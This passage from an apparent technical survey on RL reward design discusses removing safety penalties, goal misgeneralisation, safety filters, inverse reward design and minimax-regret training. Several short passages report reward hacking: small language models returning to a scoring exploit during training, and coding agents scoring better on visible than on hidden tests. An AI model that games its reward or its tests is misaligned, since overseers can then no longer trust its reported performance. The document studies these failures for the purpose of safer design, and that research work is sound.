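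### Needed for the best policy or only for learning

If removing a penalty makes the learned policy less safe, the best policy under the remaining reward may be unsafe, or it may be safe but the training run failed to find it. The second problem can also be fixed without the penalty, for example by training longer or starting from a better policy.

The task returns from the removal test help tell these apart. Let $\pi_w$ be the policy trained with the penalty and $\pi_0$ the less safe policy trained without it.

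- If $\pi_w$ has the higher task return, $\pi_0$ is not a best policy even under its own reward. The run without the penalty missed something better, so the penalty helped with learning.
- If $\pi_0$ has the higher task return, being unsafe earned the agent more than the safe behaviour that training found. The best policy probably needs the penalty, unless training missed a safe policy with an even higher task return.

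In the two-route example, an agent that takes the shortcut despite a delay of 6 has learned badly, because the detour has a higher task return. With a delay of 1, the shortcut has the higher return, so taking it is correct under the task reward.

When $\pi_0$ has the higher return, the designer can also estimate the threshold weight by dividing the gain in task return by the number of extra unsafe events. This estimate is rough because another unsafe policy may gain more return per event.

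Comparing versions trained with and without the penalty can be inconclusive, as it was for the indoor robots. The version without the penalty reached the object slightly more often, but the version with it scored slightly higher on a measure that also accounts for episode length (56.87 against 56.24). The task returns may have been nearly equal. A wasted step reduces the reward only slightly, which suggests that the best policies would collide more often without the penalty, but the published results don't show whether they would.

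A second method is to take the safe policy, delete the penalty and continue training. If collisions return and the task return rises, the unsafe behaviour earns more task reward. If the policy stays safe, the penalty may have been necessary only to reach that behaviour. This second result is weaker evidence, because the policy could have explored too little to find a better unsafe behaviour. Repeating the run with more random exploration makes the evidence stronger.

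Penalties for events that end the episode are good candidates for this test. In the assembly tasks of Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues, the arm has to touch other parts, so only contact above a maximum force counts as a collision. A collision ends the episode at once, which may be enough to make the best policies avoid collisions. An additional penalty could still help early in training.

A designer can check this by recording collisions throughout training and extending the runs without the penalty beyond the planned length, in case they catch up late, as the piano-playing hand did. If the two collision rates eventually become equal, the penalty only affected how quickly the arm learned. It may still be worth keeping, since on a real robot every collision during training can damage something.

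### Repeating the test with another learner

A removal test that uses one algorithm can't show whether the penalty is redundant under another. In the eating-and-drinking grid world, Booth and colleagues found that 68% of the experts, who refined their rewards by trial and error, had overfitted them to an algorithm or its settings. Using a removal test to decide whether to keep a penalty relies on the same kind of evidence, so it carries the same risk.

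The *MindDrive* experiments show how large the learner's effect can be. Fu and colleagues used the same reward, with all four penalties, in three versions of a standard training algorithm. The versions differed in what, if anything, they used to stabilise or vary the policy during training:

| Version of the algorithm | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No additional term | 46.73% |
| Term that encourages varied actions | 49.24% |
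| Term that keeps the policy close to the imitation-trained one | 55.09% |

The highest and lowest rates differ by 8.4 points, more than the 5.8-point difference between imitation alone and the complete system. With the first version, the system did worse than it had before reinforcement learning. Success also depended on the length of training. It was highest after two passes over the collected data and fell as low as 45.12% with more passes. A designer who tested the penalties with a different version or stopping point could easily have reached a different conclusion.

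A designer who wants to delete a penalty permanently should therefore repeat the removal test with at least one other algorithm and a few plausible settings, such as different batch sizes. Changing the batch size reversed the comparison between CaRL and Roach. The discount factor is a good setting to vary first, given its effect on the racing agent. If the penalty is redundant at a discount factor of 0.999 but not at 0.98, the designer can delete it only as long as nobody lowers the discount factor.

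## What happens when the environment changes

A removal test shows whether a penalty is redundant in the environment where the designer ran the test. If the system will be used in a different environment, the penalty's redundancy also depends on whether the agent will learn or plan again there.

### Frozen and re-optimised policies

A frozen policy is a learned policy used in a new environment without further training. Re-optimisation means training or planning again in the new environment with the same reward. In the two-route example, the detour takes 10 steps and the shortcut takes 6 steps plus a delay of $d$ for hitting the obstacle. Suppose the designer trains the agent at $d = 6$, and someone then replaces the obstacle with a lighter one, so that $d$ falls to 1.

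| Policy used at $d = 1$ | Reward with a penalty of 5 | Reward without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Detour | Detour |
| Re-optimised | Detour (cost 10, against 12) | Shortcut, with a hit every time (cost 7, against 10) |

Deleting the penalty does no harm while the policy is frozen, because the policy keeps taking the detour it learned. The deletion matters as soon as the policy is re-optimised in the changed environment.

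But keeping the penalty may not help a frozen policy either. Suppose the detour starts on the left and someone moves the obstacle there. A policy that has learned only to turn left at the start will hit the obstacle, even if every hit in training subtracted 5 from its reward. The penalty protects a frozen policy only if it changed what that policy learned, as the proximity term did for Hao's robot arm.

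An agent that keeps learning after deployment behaves like the frozen policy at first and eventually like the re-optimised one. Without a penalty, it takes the detour at $d = 1$ until it happens to try the shortcut and learns that it is faster. A few weeks without a collision are therefore weak evidence that the penalty was unnecessary.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five things that can change: where the agent starts, what it observes, how its chosen actions are carried out, the dynamics, and the reward. It also separates changes between training and deployment from changes during operation. In the published benchmarks and grid-world experiments it examines, no method did best under every kind of change. The paper concludes that good performance under one kind doesn't establish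 robustness to another.

The same caution applies to a redundant penalty. In the two-route example, a lighter obstacle changes the dynamics. A new starting point can matter just as much, because an agent that starts two steps into the shortcut at $d = 6$ turns back only if the penalty is more than 2.

### What a frozen policy has learned

The best-known demonstration that training can leave an agent's goal undetermined uses CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels. The agent started on the left, had to get past enemies and obstacles, and was rewarded for reaching a coin at the far right. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random but reachable place. The agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the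 end of the level.

During training, heading for the coin and heading for the right-hand end earned the same reward, so nothing in training favoured one over the other. Researchers now usually call this failure goal misgeneralisation. Koch and colleagues suggest three conditions for it:

- Training is varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over.
- Some other goal closely tracks the reward during training.
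- The two goals come apart in the new environment.

A redundant penalty satisfies the second condition almost by definition. If every hit delays the agent by six steps, an agent that has learned only to save time acts just like one that has learned to avoid hits. Adding a penalty to the reward doesn't determine which of these two agents will come out of training.

Training on situations that separate the two goals helps. When Koch and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the training levels, the agent skipped it less often as the share rose. But an agent loses little by ignoring such situations when they are rare. Suppose the penalty is 5, and $d = 1$ in 1% of training episodes and $d = 6$ in the rest. An agent that wrongly takes the shortcut at $d = 1$ loses 2 in those episodes, which lowers its average return by only 0.02. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax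 Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest expected return is vulnerable to this problem when such situations are rare enough, and proposes minimax regret as a more robust objective.

Koch and colleagues also built a maze with keys and chests, in which the agent earned a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It had learned to collect every key, which was useful only when keys were scarce.

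Chance can decide which goal an agent learns. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a small maze. In one experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a green line and a yellow gem. Most remained competent. Many preferred the line and others the gem, although their training runs differed only in the random seed. The preference seems to depend mainly on whether an agent had learned to detect yellow through the image's red or green channel.

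Rarer differences appeared in a batch of 512 agents trained to reach a white line. Only one of them was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A removal test with 10 training runs would have about a 2% chance of including an outlier this rare. Even then, the designer would notice the preference only by testing in an environment where it matters.

None of these experiments removed a safety penalty, so they don't show how often redundant penalties lead to unsafe frozen policies. They do show that agents that behave identically in training can behave differently elsewhere. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats predicting that later behaviour from an agent's training history as an open problem.

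### Changes that make a redundant penalty necessary

**The unsafe act reduces reward by less, or the safe alternative reduces it by more.** With a 10-step detour, the threshold weight at $d = 6$ is zero because the shortcut already takes 12 steps. If someone blocks part of the detour so that it takes 14 steps, the threshold rises to 14 − 12 = 2. Hitting the obstacle still reduces reward by the same amount, so a designer who monitors only the obstacle would miss the change.

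*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) found something similar in small language models that could earn reward either by solving problems or by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. After a period of honest solving, the models could return to the exploit as training continued. They returned sooner when the researchers capped the number of correct solutions that counted toward each training update. The cap made honest solving less rewarding and left the exploit unchanged.

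*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes between flawed rewards and environments that leave some constraints implicit. A penalty is redundant only while such a constraint holds, for example while the box is heavy. When the constraint disappears, the designer can restore it by bolting the box down, or add the penalty to the reward. Bolting the box down also protects against a frozen policy that has started to push boxes, whereas changing the reward doesn't help unless the policy is retrained.

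A collision penalty can be unnecessary while a safety filter is in place, but may be needed if someone removes the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained and deployed with the same filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots to compete in a game, likewise calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the policy learns to work with it.

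Removing the filter can change the result greatly. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), three agents had to reach their goals among four obstacles. Without the filter, policies trained with SAC, a standard learning algorithm, collided in 98.3% of episodes. Policies trained with IQL, an algorithm that stays closer to the recorded actions, collided in 8.0%. With 16 agents, policies from both algorithms collided in every episode.

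This is probably because the filter hides the difference between safe and unsafe choices. If the agent proposes to drive into an obstacle and the filter steers it around, the agent can end up in the same place, with the same reward, as if it had proposed to go around. So it has no reason to prefer the safe proposal. The fix was to also train the policy to imitate a controller whose actions the filter had corrected. With this addition, no version collided in the original setting, and between 2% and 13% of episodes with 16 agents had a collision.

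For algorithms that learn from stored experience, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also describe recording the safe action that the filter carried out instead of the unsafe one that the agent proposed. A designer therefore doesn't need a collision penalty to prepare a policy for losing its filter, but has to prepare it before the filter is removed.

**A new kind of hazard appears.** A penalty for hitting boxes doesn't cover hitting people. If the definition of the unsafe event leaves out the new hazard, keeping the penalty makes no difference. If the definition includes it, a re-optimised agent will take the penalty into account immediately, even if the penalty never applied in training. A frozen policy will not, and it may not receive the information it needs to recognise the hazard, just as Hao's robot arm received no information about its pillars.

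**The agent becomes able to use a shortcut it could not use before.** In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how an agent's capability changes the effect of a flawed reward. They used a video game and simulations of road traffic, an epidemic and blood glucose control. For each of nine flawed rewards, they trained agents with networks of different sizes, often varying the parameter count by a factor of 100 or more, and scored them on the reward the designer wanted. In five cases, this true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those it fell abruptly at a certain size.

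Five of the nine flawed rewards reduced or deleted a cost in the true reward, which makes them close to removal tests:

| Simulation | Change to the cost | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Yes, abruptly |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost deleted | Yes, abruptly |
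| Video game | Too little weight on jerky movement | No, but it fell with longer training |

In the epidemic simulation, the agent set the level of social distancing. When the reward left out the political cost, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones. This kept intensive care numbers and the average level of restrictions low, but it meant strict rules when the public saw few signs of infection. A designer who tested only small networks could easily have concluded that leaving out the political cost was harmless.

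Pan and colleagues varied capability in two ways that affect the threshold weight differently. A larger network or longer training leaves the best policy unchanged but can bring the learned policy closer to it. If the best policy without a penalty is unsafe, a weak learner may not have found it. Finer control over actions adds new policies. Suppose an agent with coarse steering always loses 6 steps when it hits the obstacle, but one with finer steering can scrape past and lose only 1. The threshold then rises from 0 to 3, even though the obstacle is the same. In the traffic simulation, agents with finer control earned about the same written reward but less true reward.

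More capable systems don't always exploit flaws more. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on tests they could see with their scores on hidden tests. The gap was smaller for stronger language models, though never zero. Part of the gap for weaker models may reflect poor programming rather than exploitation. The experiments of Pan and colleagues bear more directly on deleting a penalty, because they kept the flawed reward fixed while making the agent more capable. Even there, the true reward fell as the networks grew in only two of the five cases where a cost was reduced or deleted. A designer should repeat the removal test after a large increase in capability, but shouldn't assume that the result will change.

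### Why omitted terms tend to suffer

There is a general argument that an agent will sacrifice whatever its reward leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe a state of the world by $L$ attributes $s_1, \dots, s_L$, all of which a person wants to be high. The agent's reward mentions only some of them. Their first theorem says that if the agent's optimisation settles at a state $s^*$, every omitted attribute $k$ is at its lowest possible value:

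$$s^*_k = b_k.$$

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- A limit on resources, $C(s) \le 0$, determines which states are possible. $C$ is continuous and rises strictly with every attribute, so giving up some of one attribute always makes room for more of another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value $b_i$.
- The agent's reward is continuous and rises strictly with every attribute it mentions.
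- The agent optimises this reward fully.

The agent couldn't have settled in a state where an omitted attribute was above its minimum. It could still increase its reward by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one that the reward includes.

For example, suppose the attributes are progress and safety, neither can fall below 0, and their squares can add up to at most 100. A designer who values progress plus safety would want about 7.1 of each, for a total of 14.1. An agent rewarded only for progress chooses 10 of progress and 0 of safety, for a total of 10.

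Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the first theorem alone doesn't imply a bad outcome, since the minimum may be acceptable. A second theorem gives conditions under which the outcome becomes arbitrarily bad. Roughly, pushing the attributes far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

When hitting the obstacle delays the agent enough, the first theorem no longer applies because its assumption about resources fails. At $d = 6$, hitting the obstacle takes two steps longer than the detour. Safety and progress then rise together, so an agent that maximises progress is also safe. At $d = 1$, hitting the obstacle saves three steps, so safety and progress compete again and the best policy without a safety penalty hits the obstacle.

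The link also discourages only the specific behavior it covers. If collisions slowed Hao's robot arm down, its collision penalty could become redundant, but the reward would still not encourage the arm to keep a margin around the pillars.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) extends the argument using an economic theory in which workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. It calls reward hacking inevitable whenever the true objective has more dimensions than the evaluation. That claim is too strong without further assumptions, because leaving out a dimension does damage only when the dimensions compete. At $d = 6$, the reward measures only time while the designer cares about time and hits, but the same policy is best under the reward and the designer's objective.

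Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest letting people update the reward as conditions change. They prove that an agent which wastes no resources will improve the true outcome, at least for small changes in the state, if its reward contains the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources. Once the state has changed enough, the reward may need different attributes. Their result therefore supports deleting a redundant penalty only if someone will check again after the environment changes and can restore the penalty.

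### The untested weight of a redundant penalty

While a penalty is redundant, its weight doesn't affect the agent's best behaviour, so a badly chosen weight can go unnoticed. This is a drawback of keeping every penalty in case the environment changes, which the argument so far might suggest doing.

Suppose a hit does as much harm as losing 3 steps, so the right weight is 3, but the reward uses 50. In training, with $d = 6$ and a 10-step detour, the best policy takes the detour at either weight. The agent then moves to an environment where $d = 1$ and the detour takes 40 steps. Crossing the obstacle takes 7 steps and does harm equal to 3 more, for a true total of 10. Under the written reward the total is 57, so a re-optimised agent takes the 40-step detour.

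The table shows what re-optimised agents do at $d = 1$ for several detour lengths. Losses are relative to the best choice when a hit is worth 3 steps.

| Length of the detour | Best choice | Without a penalty | With a penalty of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Detour | Crosses, loses 2 | Detour |
| 12 | Cross | Crosses | Detour, loses 2 |
| 40 | Cross | Crosses | Detour, loses 30 |
| 60 | Cross | Crosses | Crosses |

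In general, let $h$ be the true harm of a hit and $w$ the written penalty. Deleting the penalty can lose at most $h$ in a decision like this one, because the agent wrongly crosses only when crossing saves time. Keeping a penalty that is too heavy can lose at most $w - h$, so keeping it has the smaller worst-case loss if $w$ is less than twice $h$. With a harm of 3 and a penalty of 50, deletion is safer. If a hit could injure someone and the harm is 500, deleting the penalty risks a loss of up to 500, while keeping a penalty of 50 still risks up to 450.

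Inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the training environment, is also based on the idea that a weight may mean little outside that environment.

How bad an oversized penalty can be also depends on what one compares it with. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, distinguish outcomes that are merely worse than the best possible from those that are worse than deploying no agent at all. By that standard, an oversized penalty has a useful property. Suppose the agent can do nothing, which earns zero and causes no harm, and let $T$ be its expected task return and $U$ its expected number of hits. The best policy under the written reward must be at least as good as doing nothing, so $T - wU \ge 0$. If $w \ge h$, then

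$$T - hU \ge (w - h)\,U \ge 0.$$

The agent may waste a lot of time or refuse to set off, but on average it is no worse than having no agent. Without the penalty, it could be worse on average. For example, suppose reaching the goal is worth 20, each of the 7 steps across subtracts 1, and a hit does harm worth 500. If an agent without the penalty crosses and there is a hit, it receives a reward of 13 but leaves its owner 487 worse off.

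This guarantee fails if doing nothing is dangerous, as it is for a car on a motorway. It also fails if the penalty applies to events that aren't harmful in themselves. In SafeLife, a penalty for any change from the starting state led an agent to destroy most of the growing yellow patterns. Increasing such a penalty can make the outcome worse.

### When the penalised event is only a means

A designer may penalise hits because they damage something, or only because they slow the agent down. In the second case, the penalty treats a cause of delay as if it were bad in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies the opposite case, in which a reward gives credit for a useful intermediate step as if it were the goal.

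The example has three states. In the common state, the agent gets a reward of 0 per step. If it tries to leave, it reaches the intermediate state with a small probability $\epsilon$. The reward there is $-1$ per step. The agent can stay in the intermediate state for any number of steps or move to the goal, which gives a reward of $M$ and returns it to the common state. The designer wants the highest average reward per step.

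With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a full round takes 102 steps on average. An agent that always moves on earns 99 per round, or about 0.97 per step. The written reward might instead give the intermediate state a value of 5 rather than −1, because it leads to the goal. Under that reward, an agent that stays there earns 5 per step, while one that keeps moving earns about 1.03. The agent therefore does best by staying, but its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible. Any value above 0.99 has the same effect, even though the reward for reaching the goal is 100.

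To state this generally, Marklund and colleagues use the value $V_*(s)$ of a state, which measures how much future reward the agent can expect from it, relative to the average. A written reward $\hat r$ conflates reward and value if, after rescaling and adding a constant,

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1 - \beta)\,r + \beta\,V_*,$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $c$ is positive and $\beta$, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1. Their theorem says that for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however small, the best policy under $\hat r$ earns −1 per step if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

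The theorem covers only this example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever the agent can rarely return to highly rewarding states but can easily return to valuable states that earn little reward. They cite an agent that played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward that gave credit for progress toward a key. The agent stayed at the top of a ladder on the way to the key instead of finishing the level.

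The result applies only partly to penalties. Suppose the designer adds a penalty of $w$ for each step in the intermediate state, on top of its true reward of $-1$. The agent now has even less reason to stay there. It will keep making the trip as long as $w$ is below $M - 1$, which is 99 in the example. Above that, it stays in the common state and receives 0 reward per step. An extra penalty on a necessary step therefore does damage only if it is very large, and the damage is inaction rather than the worst possible outcome.

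A penalty on the common state is far more dangerous. Suppose the written reward subtracts $w$ for each step there. Staying in the intermediate state gives a written reward of −1 per step, while making the full round gives $(0.99 - w)/1.02$ per step. Staying is better once $w$ exceeds about 2.01, and the true reward is then −1 per step again. Such a penalty could arise if a warehouse robot lost reward for every step near workers. If workers are everywhere except at the loading dock, the robot may park in the dock and block deliveries. The risk shown by the theorem therefore applies to penalties on conditions the agent can hardly avoid while doing its job, especially if there is somewhere it can stay to avoid the penalty.

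A penalty for hitting an obstacle usually isn't of this kind, because the agent can avoid hits and still reach its goal. But it can still treat hits as bad in themselves when they are bad only because of their effects. Suppose a hit only causes delay, and the designer added a penalty of 5 because hits wasted 6 steps in training. With the lighter obstacle, a hit wastes only 1 step, so the shortcut takes 7 steps, but the penalty makes a re-optimised agent take the 10-step detour. Deleting the penalty is then correct in both environments. If the hit also breaks something, deleting the penalty is harmless in training but wrong after the change. The designer can tell these cases apart by asking whether a hit would still matter if it caused no delay.

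## Choosing training environments in which the penalty matters

### Inverse reward design

Suppose an engineer builds a robot that has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt, and it behaves well. She never thought of lava, so her reward has no penalty for it. A lava penalty would have changed nothing on her maps, so she could not tell from the tests that it was missing. When the robot later encounters lava on its shortest route, it drives into the lava.

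*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to argue that a robot should treat its written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. The strength of that evidence depends on the environment in which she tested the reward.

Their model describes a run $\xi$ by a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of steps on grass and the number on lava. A reward is a list of weights $w$, one per feature, and the return is $w \cdot \phi(\xi)$. The designer has true weights $w^*$ in mind but writes down $\tilde w$. An agent that optimises $\tilde w$ in the training environment $\tilde M$ produces average feature counts $\tilde\phi$. The model assumes that she is more likely to write a reward if the resulting behaviour is good by her true weights:

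$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi\big).$$

The number $\beta$ measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate for the true weights:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi\big)}{Z(w^*)}\, P(w^*).$$

$P(w^*)$ is the probability of $w^*$ before anyone sees the written reward, and $Z(w^*)$ sums the exponential term over every reward she could have written. On maps without lava, the lava count is zero whatever she writes. The lava weight therefore drops out of both the exponential and $Z$, so the written reward contains no evidence about that weight.

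The same happens to a redundant collision penalty. Take the two-route example, with a 10-step detour and a 6-step shortcut on which a hit causes a delay of $d$. Suppose the true harm of a hit is worth either 0 or 5 steps, with equal probability, and the designer writes a penalty of either 0 or 5. With $\beta = 1$ and an agent that always takes the best route, the model gives:

| Training environment | Probability that the harm is 5, if she writes 5 | Probability that the harm is 5, if she writes 0 |
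|---|---|---|
| $d = 6$ | 50% | 50% |
| $d = 1$ | 95% | 11% |

At $d = 6$ the agent takes the detour under either penalty, so her choice between them is uninformative. At $d = 1$ the two penalties lead to different routes, and choosing the wrong penalty would lose 2 or 3 steps by her own standard.

Knowing the probabilities isn't enough to make the robot careful. Suppose the designer tested at $d = 6$ and the robot then has to plan at $d = 1$. The average harm is 2.5, so the shortcut costs 7 + 2.5 = 9.5 on average and the robot takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore plan for the worst case. They draw a set of candidate weights $w_i$ from the distribution and choose the route

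$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi\ \min_i\ w_i \cdot \phi(\xi).$$

In the worst case the shortcut costs 12, so the robot takes the detour.

Two details of this step made a large difference. Taking the worst weights separately at each time step was much more robust than taking them once for the whole route, probably because one sample then doesn't have to contain the worst case for every kind of terrain. The comparison also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to a feature can change which route is best in the worst case. Of the three reference points tested, the average feature counts from training worked best.

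The method was tested on grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In one version, the robot could detect lava, but the reward's weight on lava was arbitrary. In another, it had two sensors that agreed in training, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as a target. In the hardest versions, it had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each cell. The designer wanted a reward of 1 for a target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and fitted a reward function to 1,000 examples of these three terrains.

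Robots that followed the written reward literally often drove into lava, and inverse reward design substantially reduced this. The method worked about as well without a lava detector as with one, as long as the reward was a linear function of the 50 numbers describing each cell. Every method did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label each cell and then rewarded the labels. A single lava cell misclassified as a target can be enough to attract the robot.

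The method has several limits. The candidate rewards must include one close to the true reward, but the experiments allow only weighted sums of known features. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no such sum would fit. The calculation also requires solving a planning problem for many candidate rewards, which is slow in a large environment. And a robot that plans for the worst case avoids everything unfamiliar, even a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important. A designer can avoid much of this caution by testing at $d = 1$ from the start.

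### A separate reward for each environment

Testing in more environments makes the reward harder to write, because a change that fixes the behaviour in one can break it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward $\tilde w_i$ for each environment $\tilde M_i$. They then combine the rewards by multiplying the probabilities from inverse reward design:

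$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w_{1:N}, \tilde M_{1:N}) \propto P(w^*) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w^*, \tilde M_i).$$

In the two-route example, an environment with $d = 6$ multiplies both candidates by the same factor, so their probabilities don't change. The designer can write any penalty there without making the combined reward worse. In an environment with $d = 1$, writing a penalty of 5 moves the probabilities to 95% and 5%. The robot plans with the average of the resulting distribution, which is less cautious than planning for the worst case.

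Ratner and colleagues compared writing a separate reward for each environment with the usual method of writing one reward for all environments. In one study, 30 people adjusted sliders to set rewards for five grid maps. In another, 60 people set four weights for a robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average. It also led to 69.8% less regret (the return lost compared with the best policy) in new environments.

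Follow-up studies varied the difficulty and number of the grid maps, and the advantage shrank to 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. The advantage was largest when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. The trade-offs were trivial under either method when each map had only two types, and people had to set every weight on every map anyway when each had all five.

People finished faster on maps where many different rewards produced the desired route, but the rewards they wrote for those maps led to more regret in new environments. When any penalty weight works on a map, writing a reward for it is easy, but the map gives little information about the right weight.

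The experiments leave out one difficulty of real reward design, which is deciding what the robot should do. Ratner and colleagues showed participants the route that the robot should take, so the participants didn't have to decide how it should behave near the vase. A designer who builds an environment to test a penalty has to make that decision first.

### Training where the policy loses the most

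Even if the training set includes environments where the penalty matters, they may be too rare to affect the learned policy. In the earlier example, an agent with a penalty of 5 wrongly took the shortcut in the 1% of episodes with $d = 1$ and lost only 0.02 on average.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies a training method that looks for such environments and uses them more often. For a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\theta$ (a "level" in the paper), regret is

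$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta),$$

where $V$ is the expected return. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest under the worst mix of levels. In the example, the regret is 0 at $d = 6$ and 2 at $d = 1$. The training software therefore selects levels with $d = 1$, and the agent's average loss rises from 0.02 toward 2.

The paper proves two theorems about goal misgeneralisation. Both concern levels that separate the true goal from a substitute, meaning levels where some best policy for the substitute loses more than $C$ of true return.

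The first theorem concerns ordinary training, with returns scaled between 0 and 1. Suppose separating levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a share $\beta$ of deployment, and training finds a policy whose average return may fall short of the best by up to $\varepsilon$. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, one such policy pursues the substitute goal everywhere and loses more than $\beta C$ in deployment. The theorem doesn't give the probability that training finds this policy.

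The second theorem is that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under any mix of the same levels. This holds because a policy that can observe which level it is in can act optimally in each, so the smallest worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ under the worst mix, and therefore under any deployment mix.

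The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't tell the levels apart, as Hao's robot arm could not when the pillars changed size.

The researchers tested the method in three kinds of maze, using between 0.001% and 10% separating levels, as well as none at all. Ordinary training drew levels at random and needed a substantial share of separating levels to produce the intended behaviour:

| Intended goal | Substitute goal | Share that ordinary training needed |
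|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Reach a dish | About 1% |
| Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

They compared this with two regret-based methods. One stores high-regret levels and replays them. The other also edits stored levels slightly, for example by moving a wall. In the corner maze, both methods produced the intended behaviour with 1% separating levels. When the editing method was given the exact best return for each level, it remained robust in all three mazes at every share of separating levels above zero, down to 1 in 100,000.

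The replay method seldom found separating levels to store when they were very rare, and it could not find any when the original set had none. In that case, the editing method also failed if its edits kept the cheese in the corner, but it succeeded once edits could move the cheese anywhere. A designer therefore has to make sure that the software can generate the relevant change, such as a lighter obstacle.

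The other main failure came from estimating regret. In practice nobody knows the best return for every level, so the software used the highest return the agent had achieved on that level. In the maze with keys and chests, the agent rarely did well on the separating levels, so its regret was underestimated. The editing method then did worse than ordinary training.

Choosing levels where the agent's return is lowest cannot replace measuring regret. Some mazes have no route to the cheese, so they always give the lowest return and the agent learns nothing from them. These mazes have zero regret, because no policy could do better. In the experiments, choosing levels by lowest return failed to produce a capable policy in any kind of level.

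### Regret cannot reveal a deleted penalty

Minimax-regret training measures regret with the written reward. The paper assumes that this reward is correct in the separating levels, and acknowledges that it may not be. If the designer has deleted a penalty, the method can make the agent less safe. At $d = 1$, the regret of each route is:

| Route | Regret with a penalty of 5 | Regret without a penalty |
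|---|---|---|
| Detour | 0 | 3 |
| Shortcut | 2 | 0 |

Without the penalty, an agent that safely takes the detour at $d = 1$ has a regret of 3. The software then selects more of these levels and trains the agent to hit the obstacle.

A designer who still has the original reward can use the same search as a test. They train without the penalty and then look for environments where the resulting policy has the highest regret under the reward with the penalty. If the agent takes the best route for the task reward, deleting a penalty of $w$ from the two-route example produces a regret of

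$$w - w^*$$

whenever the threshold weight $w^*$ lies between 0 and $w$. With a penalty of 5, the regret is 2 at $d = 1$, where the threshold is 3. At $d = 3$ the threshold is only 1 and the regret is 4, because the agent accepts a hit to save a single step. The search therefore favours environments where a small penalty would have been enough.

This works only for a penalty that someone has written down, so a person has to look at the behaviour to find one that nobody has thought of. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) describes an approach by He and Dragan in which software looks for unusual environments where the written reward fails, and the designer then revises the reward.

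### How many environments pin down a reward

Research on inverse reinforcement learning also gives some idea of how many environments are needed to distinguish rewards that lead to the same behaviour in one of them.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the number can be small if the experimenter can choose any dynamics. They consider rewards that depend only on the state, and assume that the experimenter sees what the agent would do in every state. The method has two stages:

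1. Pair up the states and let the agent choose which state of each pair to stay in. Each round halves the candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst state.
2. In every other state, offer the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjusting the odds from one environment to the next narrows down how much each state is worth.

Each environment tests many states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with $\log(n/\epsilon)$, where $n$ is the number of states and $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 1% of the reward range, about 20 environments are enough. These environments determine the reward except for its scale and an added constant, which cannot be inferred from behaviour.

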